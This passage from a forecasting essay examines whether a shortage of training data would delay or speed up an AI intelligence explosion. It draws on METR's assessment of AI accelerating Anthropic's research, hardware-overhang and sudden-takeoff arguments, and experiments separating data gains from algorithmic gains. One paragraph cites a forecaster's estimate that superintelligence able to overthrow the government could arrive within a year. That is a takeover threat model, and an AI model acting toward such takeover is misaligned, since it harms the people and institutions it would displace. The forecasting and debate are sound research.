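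When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

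Such a speedup would imply that AI has taken over a very large part of researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both algorithms and training computation. Growth in computation hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If research labour and experimental computation matter equally in finding better algorithms, progress increases with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first and Anthropic has been moving quickly for months.

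A researcher who hands half of a job to AI and does the other half at the old speed gets at most twice as much done. Getting ten times as much done requires handing over at least 90% of the job, and even four times, the low end of Cotra's range, requires at least 75%. If her estimate is right, Anthropic's models must already have enough data, or good enough ways of learning without it, for most of what its researchers do.

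However, the estimate comes from a simple model and would be lower if labour counted for more than half. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times from their internal models, which is consistent with the estimate, but METR had doubted this kind of self-report in May.

AI still mostly assists researchers. The organisation Globaia, summarising METR's findings, notes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions entirely by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with AI completing 26% of the work under light supervision, since those tasks may not be the most important ones.

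METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). That would be strong evidence against an imminent data shortage if outsiders could see the reasoning. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's is sure how to interpret it.

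Before the report, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

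Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks models can practise most. The METR assessment therefore can't show whether AI is getting better at the parts of research without clear answers. Public tests probably won't settle this soon either. In a November update based on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that models' research skills are improving quickly but getting harder to measure.

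### Choosing what to work on

The case for a data shortage is strongest for research taste. A study from the summer of 2026 tested whether AI agents could do AI research by themselves. It gave them questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the answers couldn't have been in their training data. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the agents as able to build the machinery for an experiment but very bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would answer the question, and abandoning an approach that had failed. This is what we would expect if skills learned through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks don't carry over to judgement, though a single study can't establish that.

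Anthropic's test with the 129 wrong turns gave more encouraging results. A judge that could see how each session ended rated the model's next step better than the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This suggests that models are improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than their users, since Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which models were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

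The tests differ in how soon the right answer is known. A bad next step in debugging usually becomes apparent within hours, so a company can collect thousands of examples with known outcomes. A research proposal may take a year to produce results, and most are never carried out. Until there are results, a proposal can be scored only by expert opinion. Where experts disagree, a model trained on their opinions would be learning from noisy labels and would need many more examples to learn the same amount.

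AI companies have records of which of their projects worked, but those records leave out the projects that nobody approved. To learn whether a rejected idea was good, a company would have to try it.

Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In the least likely of its three scenarios for the future, more computation and data can't produce that judgement, and progress has to wait for a new idea. Anthropic adds that explaining jokes also once seemed beyond AI, until models got good at it.

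### Which steps of the argument hold up

The fourth step, that filling the gaps takes years, has weakened the most in 2026. An increase from 1% to 26% in five months means that Anthropic has quickly covered a large part of its researchers' workflow, whatever mix of data, practice and general ability made that possible. The claim that nobody recorded the necessary data has also weakened for work done at a keyboard, such as programming, debugging and running experiments, but hardly at all for decisions that companies make only a few times a year or can't judge until much later.

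AI research needs many skills, but Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace while its models still lacked some of them, so a gap in one skill doesn't hold everything else back. The claim that reinforcement learning transfers weakly has held up best. The agents' poor results on unpublished research questions support it, and the 52-fold speedup and the gains on Anthropic's capabilities index don't count against it because both concern checkable tasks.

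Some sceptics have changed their minds anyway. Transformer reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspected AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of examples from human experts in every field. By November he expected superintelligence by 2030 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). He was one of several people who revised their timelines after METR published its assessment.

AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so a shortage of data is unlikely to postpone that stage. It could still postpone full automation if companies continue to need people to choose problems and decide when to give up on them. How much that would delay parity depends on whether many fast AI researchers with mediocre judgement can match a human team with good judgement. A company could test this by letting its AI systems run a research programme for several months, including choosing the problems,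 and comparing the results with those of researchers working without AI. The weak-supervision experiment in April came closest to this test, but people chose the problem.

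## Whether a later arrival makes for a faster takeoff

In the worked example, a company that starts two years late goes through the same doublings as one that starts on time. But chip makers would keep producing AI chips during the delay, so the late company would start with many more of them. A data wall could therefore postpone human-level AI and make the takeoff that follows more sudden.

For a later arrival to make takeoff faster, progress on current methods would have to stall for lack of data while companies kept buying chips, for example to serve existing customers. Someone would then have to find a learning method that needs far less data. Transformer reports that better sample efficiency will probably require new methods. Because the chips would already be installed, the new method could run on a large share of them almost at once. Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for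 hardware already in place when better software arrives.

### What three years of extra chips would do

Suppose the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, roughly its recent pace. There would then be 3.3 times as much computing power when takeoff starts after a one-year delay, 11 times as much after two years and 36 times as much after three (3.3³). After a three-year delay, a company with the same share of the total could run 36 times as many AI researchers and give them 36 times as much computation for experiments.

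With no delay, the first ten doublings in the worked example take 18 months. If research went 36 times as fast, they would take about two weeks. That is too optimistic, because many of the extra researchers would duplicate each other's work and some experiments take a fixed time. If research speed grew only with the square root of the extra resources, it would be six times as fast, and the ten doublings would take three months. In both cases each doubling still takes 0.8 times as long as the last, because the extra chips shorten every doubling by the same factor. For the same reason, extra chips can make a loop start much faster without making a fading loop accelerate.

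The late company wouldn't catch up, either. Three years of waiting and three months of takeoff add up to 39 months, compared with 18 for the company that started on time.

An overhang makes the start of takeoff sudden only if the new method works so well from the beginning that the company jumps from well below parity to far above it. If the method improved gradually, the extra chips would bring parity forward, and the takeoff would begin at about the usual speed. With 36 times as many chips, a company reaches the total output that counts as parity when its AI researchers are only a thirty-sixth as productive per chip as they would otherwise need to be.

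### Byrnes's case for a late and sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn like the brain, makes the fullest case for such a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, whatever data or reinforcement learning developers add. He expects somebody to discover a different algorithm, similar to the one the human cortex uses, in "probably 5–25 years". He thinks superintelligence would follow within two years after the new method first seems relevant to human-level AI, and he doesn't rule out a single training run going from one stage to the other within a week.

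Byrnes's main reason is that language models get their abilities by imitating people, which gives them impressive skills early, but it is unclear how they could get far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. Byrnes therefore thinks that any obstacle keeping a brain-like system below superintelligence would also have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do those things, little would be left to solve. He guesses that the rest would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, the same stretch takes millions of person-years.

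Accumulated chips matter less in Byrnes's account than in the overhang argument. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He thinks training would take a couple of weeks on about ten data-centre chips. If he is right, the world already has far more hardware than the first system would need, and a longer wait would mainly allow more copies to run. He expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies.

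He doesn't rely on a feedback loop, since AI that can do excellent AI research would only shorten the last part of an already short period. He doesn't rely on a data wall either, because he thinks language models learn in the wrong way and would fall short even with plenty of human data.

A reply under the essay disputes the jump. The commenter expects researchers to start with a weak version of the new method, run it on a very large cluster and combine it with language models. Researchers could also train it to imitate people, which would make it useful sooner. On this view, someone would automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Extra chips would then bring the start of the takeoff forward, as in the gradual case above.

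Byrnes asks anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name an obstacle that would let the new method do impressive work yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. One commenter suggests computational efficiency, since early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while.

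The two also interpret the history of game-playing AI differently. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get the program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far past that level. The commenter calculates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human Go skill with each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, and the extra chips from a three-year delay would provide enough only for the low end of that range.

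For future AI systems that match top humans, the commenter expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. Thirty-six times the computation would then add just under two standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average person in a field and one in the top 3%. That is a large gain, but only about a third of the distance from skilled to strongly superhuman.

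Events since June 2025 have gone against one part of Byrnes's view. He predicted that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like programming tools, and wouldn't discover the next method themselves. But METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speedup. Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, a math problem with a million-dollar prize, to show that an answer can stay hidden for a long time however much people want it. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026.

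Current models may still lack something that human-level AI needs. Dwarkesh Patel observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve the most famous open problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. If what's missing is a new learning method, today's models could help researchers find it, and the sooner they found it, the fewer chips would have accumulated by then.

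### How long a stall would last, and what would happen to the chips

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that if scaling stopped working, AI companies would spend a few confused months trying alternatives that researchers had already proposed. Progress would then resume from where language models had stopped, at about the same rate. During a six-month stall, chip growth of 3.3-fold a year would add a factor of only 1.8.

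The same post also considers a longer wait, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so an equally important invention might take another nine, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have, they could quickly give a new method enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. Astral Codex Ten uses this to argue that needing a new method wouldn't delay human-level AI by much, but the same point also supports the overhang argument.

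The weakest part of the overhang argument is the assumption that chips would keep accumulating through a long stall. Companies buy chips partly because they expect each generation of models to be better than the last. If models stopped improving, investors might put in less money. Cunningham and colleagues note that even without a stall, growth in computing may run into limits on power, capital or the size of the economy. If a stall cut yearly growth in the stock of computing from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold, the stock would grow 3.4-fold over three years instead of 36-fold. If companies bought no chips and retired a quarter of their stock each year, it would shrink to about 42% of its original size over the same period.

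Even then, a lot of hardware would be left. The commenter on Byrnes's essay mentions data centres built for language models that might still be "lying around" when a better method appears. A moderate stall would leave a larger overhang than either a quick recovery or a severe bust, because existing products would still earn enough to pay for new chips while there was no better method to use them.

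### Why a late start may mean a slow takeoff

A delay is also evidence about how hard the problem is. If AI research is slow to automate because each of the many skills involved needs its own data or new ideas, improving AI beyond human level would probably require more of the same work, so a late start would predict a slow takeoff. But if one missing idea caused the delay, progress might be very fast once someone found it. Byrnes thinks the missing idea is the more likely explanation. Someone who expects long timelines but doesn't know the cause should give some weight to both explanations.

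Cotra expects slow takeoffs and long timelines to go together. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she compares forecasts that all assume AI can do the intellectual work of scientists by 2028. On the fast view, a feedback loop in software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical work behind AI, including making the hardware, which takes longer. She fixed the date only to simplify the comparison, and writes that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect that level of AI to arrive later, and more of the speedup to happen before it does.

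In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings led him to expect full automation of AI research much sooner and to be moderately more confident that progress would accelerate afterwards. If AI is already speeding up research more than he had thought, the feedback loop is probably stronger too. By the same logic, a data wall that visibly reduced AI's contribution to research would be evidence that full automation will come later and that the loop is weaker.

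Partial automation could also leave less to discover once the new method arrives. Chan and colleagues start from a pace of one doubling in software efficiency every 4.5 months. At that pace, efficiency would double eight times in a three-year wait, making software about 250 times as efficient. A stall would probably slow the pace, but AI assistance might raise it. If the new method could use the same improvements, the company would start its loop with better software and fewer doublings left before the physical limits, so the jump after the breakthrough would be smaller. If the method were as different from a language model as Byrnes expects, few of the improvements would carry over, and most of its own easy gains would remain.

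### How forecasters combine the two

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, discussed their forecasts on 27 November in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance (in his own words, 10–20% over the next three years) that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%, and thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research in 2027.

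Erdil traces the difference mainly to how much each of them believes in a software-only loop, in which he treats both chips and non-synthetic data as roughly fixed. To produce an explosion, the loop would have to deliver something like ten years of progress in six months, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely. He therefore sees the date and speed of takeoff as closely linked, since a strong loop is the main way superintelligence could come very soon.

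Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. He, Cotra and Kokotajlo each gave a median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs in *AI Timelines*, a dialogue held while Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. In April 2025 Erdil told Patel he still thought human-level AI was about three decades away. The questions differ, so the estimates aren't strictly comparable, but his timeline has clearly shortened.

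Patel has shortened his timelines but still expects a sudden takeoff. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He thought companies wouldn't bother to train models on one skill after another if a human-like learner were close. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and he expected automated research to then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. A forecaster can therefore expect progress to come sooner and still expect it to be sudden, if the expected cause of the suddenness changes.

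Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, also combines short timelines with a fast takeoff. Speaking for himself in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with, so he doesn't expect takeoff to wait for data from the outside world.

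Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. Some of them mean something weaker by "human-level AI" than she does, which makes their timelines look shorter and their takeoffs look longer.

Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" as research accelerates, while Erdil sees the stock of human data as one of the fixed resources that could hold research back. Kokotajlo's position is easier to defend if past software progress came mostly from algorithms that learn more from the same data. If that progress depended on people collecting better data, a software-only loop would need a replacement for their work.

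## How much of past software progress came from better data

People who forecast a software intelligence explosion usually start from how fast AI software has improved and ask how that pace would change if AI did the research. They often call this improvement "algorithmic progress", but nobody observes it directly. Researchers measure how much more capable AI models have become, subtract the part that extra training computation would explain, and attribute the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity growth. Under this method, better training data counts as algorithmic progress, even if no algorithm has changed.

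Davidson's own forecasts rely on this figure, but he writes in his Forethought essay that such forecasts are too aggressive if data becomes much harder to improve once an explosion starts. The returns to research, r, are roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, so if part of software progress stops, r falls in proportion. If r is 1.5, losing the source of a third of past progress would lower it to 1, the threshold for acceleration. If r is 1.2, losing the source of a sixth would be enough.

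### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers measure software progress by choosing a level of ability, such as a test score, and working out how much less computation models need each year to reach it. If last year's models needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations and this year's need 10²⁴, software has improved threefold. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with the open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same amount of computation to train but does much better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Ho uses earlier GPT models to estimate how much extra computation GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

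In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year, or halving every eight months. After later corrections to the data, the 95% interval is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Later studies have central estimates between 3-fold and 20-fold. Ho's best guess is now about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says he might give a different number on another day.

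The intervals are wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and because models soon score too highly on any one test for it to distinguish between them. Comparing only a few models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Sustained for a year, that pace would be a 240-million-fold improvement (5¹²). The 2024 estimate also assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this could have made progress look as much as nine times too fast or too slow.

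### Millidge's case for data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two networks have fairly similar designs.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed in August 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train models on almost unfiltered web pages, but they now use large amounts of material written or generated to teach the skills they test. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which are small but get good results from carefully chosen data, and how much AI companies pay data suppliers such as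 Surge AI and Scale AI.

Millidge doesn't expect this to continue at the same rate. He thinks the easy gains from data are slowing while real algorithmic advances such as Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's parameters, are becoming more common. He says his argument rests on experience in the field, not on detailed evidence.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can exaggerate measured software progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training computation. Researchers usually count only the small model's computation, so they record a thirty- or fortyfold gain. But a company running a software-only loop would have to train both models on the same fixed stock of chips. Ho thinks distillation matters less for the most advanced models, though he doesn't rule it out there. He also isn't convinced that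 data explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

Public information is often not enough to determine what made a particular model better. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation. One commentator took this as evidence that DeepMind had better unpublished methods. Steven Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

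Millidge suggested an experiment to separate the effect of better data from that of better model design, in which a 2022 design and a 2025 design are each trained on 2022 data and on 2025 data to see which change helps more.

### Patel's experiment

Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text collection and one openly published training recipe, which specifies the network's design and how training adjusts it. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections started with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and ended with UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick useful pages from scrapes of the whole web.

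Developers usually compare models in pretraining by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Patel and his co-author couldn't do this because the models had trained on different text, so they gave them all the same ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They used five amounts of computation between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, and varied the size of the model at each one to find the best use of that computation. They could then express each improvement as a saving in computation. If a new text collection lets a model reach a score with 10¹⁸ operations that used to take 10¹⁹, it cuts the computation needed by a factor of ten.

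At the largest budget, the newer text was worth a factor of 12.0, or about 1.51-fold a year, and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7, or about 1.24-fold a year. All 49 combinations of recipe and text were also trained at one of the smaller budgets. A model in which each recipe and each text collection adds a fixed number of points to the score explained 88% of the variance, so old recipes also got most of the benefit of better text.

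However, the two savings in computation overlap. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 gained only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the product of the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, is about 44. If both factors are measured from the same 2019 starting point, a developer who changed the text first would gain 12-fold from it and then only 1.25-fold from the recipes. A developer who changed the recipes first would gain 3.7-fold and then about fourfold from the text. Data's share of the total on a logarithmic scale is therefore between about half and nine tenths. Data contributes more in either order, but the experiment doesn't determine the exact split.

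The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and his co-author weren't surprised, since most of that material does little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The models trained on the Pile might have done much better on a programming test.

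The experiment's small scale is a bigger problem. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, the next big step for developers in 2025, would be a hundred million times larger than the biggest run in the experiment. Many improvements to models matter mainly in large runs, where they prevent training from becoming unstable or chips from running out of memory, so they show little benefit in small ones.

Filtering probably helps small models more than large ones. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) as finding that filtering helps less as computation grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one has room to learn from the bad text along with the good. If developers filter heavily for a large model, they also have to train it on the remaining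 text many times.

Both of these effects would make data look more important in the experiment than it is for the largest models. But the experiment leaves out most of the data that developers now pay for, including expert demonstrations, synthetic text and reinforcement learning tasks. Most of the collections it compares are selections from one public archive of the web, Common Crawl, so the twelvefold gain reflects better selection from that archive and doesn't include any gain from creating new material.

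### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for software progress without relying on data. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They then removed well-known improvements from a small model one by one and measured how much more computation it needed. Removing most of them increased the computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made a modern transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7.

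Most of the missing progress appeared in experiments with models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold for small runs and 29-fold for larger ones. Extending the trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold for runs typical of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. A developer who switched to transformers in 2017 and then only bought more chips would therefore seem to make rapid algorithmic progress every year without any new ideas.

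The other large gain, a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, came from Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which replaced a rule that recommended less text. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Hoffmann's rule together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain 6.5 times as large.

These figures involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times smaller than the 2023 runs the trend extends to. The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the transformer's lead.

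The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. Successively larger models of this type seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but they are twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size, so the yearly improvement over that baseline is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend could be predicting gains that developers already have.

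A software-only loop would not get these gains from growing computation. Forethought used an earlier version of the paper to estimate their size in its notes. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold at the scale developers were actually using, doubling every 7 months, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, doubling every 13 months. Even the smaller gain came almost entirely from the one-time switch to transformers.

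Davidson accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with a fixed amount of training computation, which would halve r. The central estimates of r for the three AI subfields, 1.2 to 1.9, would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, so none of the loops would accelerate. He says this could "very plausibly" prevent a software intelligence explosion. He counts this as a limit on computing power, not data, because such a loop by definition runs on a nearly fixed number of chips, and the limit would apply however much data the company had.

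That makes sense once the loop is running. Before then, while companies are still adding chips, a shortage of text could block some of the same gains, because most of the benefit of Hoffmann's rule comes from using more text for each parameter.

### Whether fixed computing power would really halve r

Ho's higher estimate of software progress raises r. A yearly gain of 10-fold instead of 3-fold would roughly double it, canceling the halving. After considering both corrections, Ho still finds a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, though possible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

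A team at the University of Chicago also concluded, from a literature review and small tests, that developers needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the biggest advances. One member of the team describes the work in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore be unable to tell which new idea was as important as the transformer.

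Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger ones, so there was less reward for methods that get more out of small runs. If the number of chips were fixed, AI researchers might look for such methods, as university researchers already do to some extent. The transformer's growing advantage arose while computation was growing quickly, so it may be a poor guide to what researchers would find if that growth stopped.

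Forethought's notes add that each increase in computing power could make new kinds of algorithms worth finding. A loop that started later, with far more chips, might then have more left to discover than past progress suggests. On this view, algorithmic progress up to 2025 is weaker evidence for either a high or a low r at a much larger scale.

### What the measurements can and can't say about data

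The paper by Gundlach and colleagues is weaker evidence about data's contribution than it may seem, partly because it tested no changes of dataset. An earlier version left only about a factor of three unexplained. One online commentator noted that, on a naive reading, this would be the most that data could have contributed in eleven years. But the commentator objected that the paper measured loss, whereas better data is especially likely to improve performance on useful tasks. Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, replied that the paper doesn't claim that data fills the gap, or that it explains improvements in capability more generally, and agreed that the relationship between loss and performance on useful tasks isn't well understood.

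Loss can fail to reflect most of the benefit of better data. A model trained on clear explanations and worked examples may answer many more questions correctly while predicting ordinary web text hardly any better. The 3-fold yearly estimate by Ho and colleagues also relied on loss, so it probably includes little progress from data. Studies that use test scores do capture that progress, and Ho now relies partly on their higher estimates.

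The 3-fold estimate may depend heavily on growing computation, but it wouldn't fall much if data stopped improving. The 10-fold estimate includes gains from data that may not continue, so Davidson's concern about data quality applies mainly to forecasts that use it.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to divide the progress by type. He attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, about 30% a year, to better core algorithms, not counting the transformer and the correct balance of text and parameters. Engineers also work hard to use chips efficiently, but he thinks those gains have a ceiling because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. He puts better data in a separate category. He says he has no experience training language models.

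Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Over seven years, those factors imply gains of about 35% a year from data and 26% from algorithms, compared with 51% and 24% in Patel's experiment. Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to 600 and didn't measure them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

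Several commentators objected to his estimate for algorithms. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and said that Muon alone was worth a factor of two. The team had deliberately stopped at 2023, the last year of the estimate they were trying to explain.

Another objection is that data and algorithms are hard to separate. Tasks for reinforcement learning are data, but they were of little use until researchers worked out how to train language models on them, so the gains can't be credited to the tasks or the training method alone. A program that learns by playing against itself produces its own data, and most people would call that an advance in algorithms. The important question for a data wall is whether an improvement used up material that people had made, and classifying it as data or algorithms answers that only roughly.

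### A finite stock or faster research

Patel's result might favour a data wall, because if most gains in pretraining came from choosing better text from a fixed archive, they should end when developers have found the best of it. Cunningham and colleagues also think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost. Patel sees no particular reason to think that progress is about to stall, but he considers the question important because he didn't test whether synthetic data can replace new text.

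AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt drew a different conclusion from the same result. Much of the improvement in text collections came from repeatedly trying a new filter or mixture, training a model on it, and checking whether the score rose, which automated researchers could do well. An AI system could run many such tests in parallel and wouldn't need much research taste to judge the results. If so, this data work might speed up a great deal once AI takes over the research.

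These two conclusions are compatible, because faster research can use up a finite stock of improvements sooner. Suppose better data selection could still improve efficiency another tenfold. At the 1.51-fold yearly pace in Patel's experiment, that would take about five and a half years. Automated researchers working ten times as fast would finish in about seven months, and progress from this source would then stop. Anyone who measured the pace during those months would see a strong acceleration and might expect it to continue.

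Small test runs could also mislead the automated researchers. If filtering helps small models and harms large ones, a filter that performs best in thousands of small runs may be the wrong choice for the main training run. The company would have to test its best candidates at a larger scale, using chips it also needs for other work.

In July 2026, METR tested AI agents on a similar kind of work, making a small language model train faster, though this involved improving code rather than data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People working on the same problem paid more for early gains, roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. If agents run out of ideas for selecting text in the same way, they would quickly make the obvious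 improvements and leave the rest to people. A better model might get further, since the test used the agents available in mid-2026.

Post-training data may not run out in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think that its supply can grow more easily than that of web text, that AI could automate some of the work of producing it, and that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments. Ho suggests that a company might get a software intelligence explosion by building better environments, because improvements in data may depend less on growing computation than new algorithms do. He points out that models improved in the year before his review although training computation grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need ever larger runs.

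Most of the recent gains came from this later stage of training, which Patel's experiment doesn't cover. Neither his twelvefold figure nor the threefold yearly estimate measures how much of those gains came from human work. A developer could measure this by training two models with the same algorithms and computation, one on tasks that people built and the other on the same number of tasks that AI built. If the second model did as well as the first, the developer could hand this source of progress over to AI along with the rest of its research.

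## Whether a software-only loop needs new human data

Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that a software-only loop might not need more human data to keep going, even if better data drove much of past progress. Forecasters define software progress as reaching the same capability with less computation and less data, so he doesn't think it depends on a growing supply of data. AI companies have needed more chips to run exponentially more experiments, but they can use the same text in every experiment. The loop also runs on a nearly fixed number of chips, which can process only a limited amount of text, so a company would have little use for a hundred times more.

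His argument is about the quantity of data. He does expect human data to become less useful as AI systems overtake the people who made it, and he thinks that will slow the loop.

### How much text a fixed stock of chips can use

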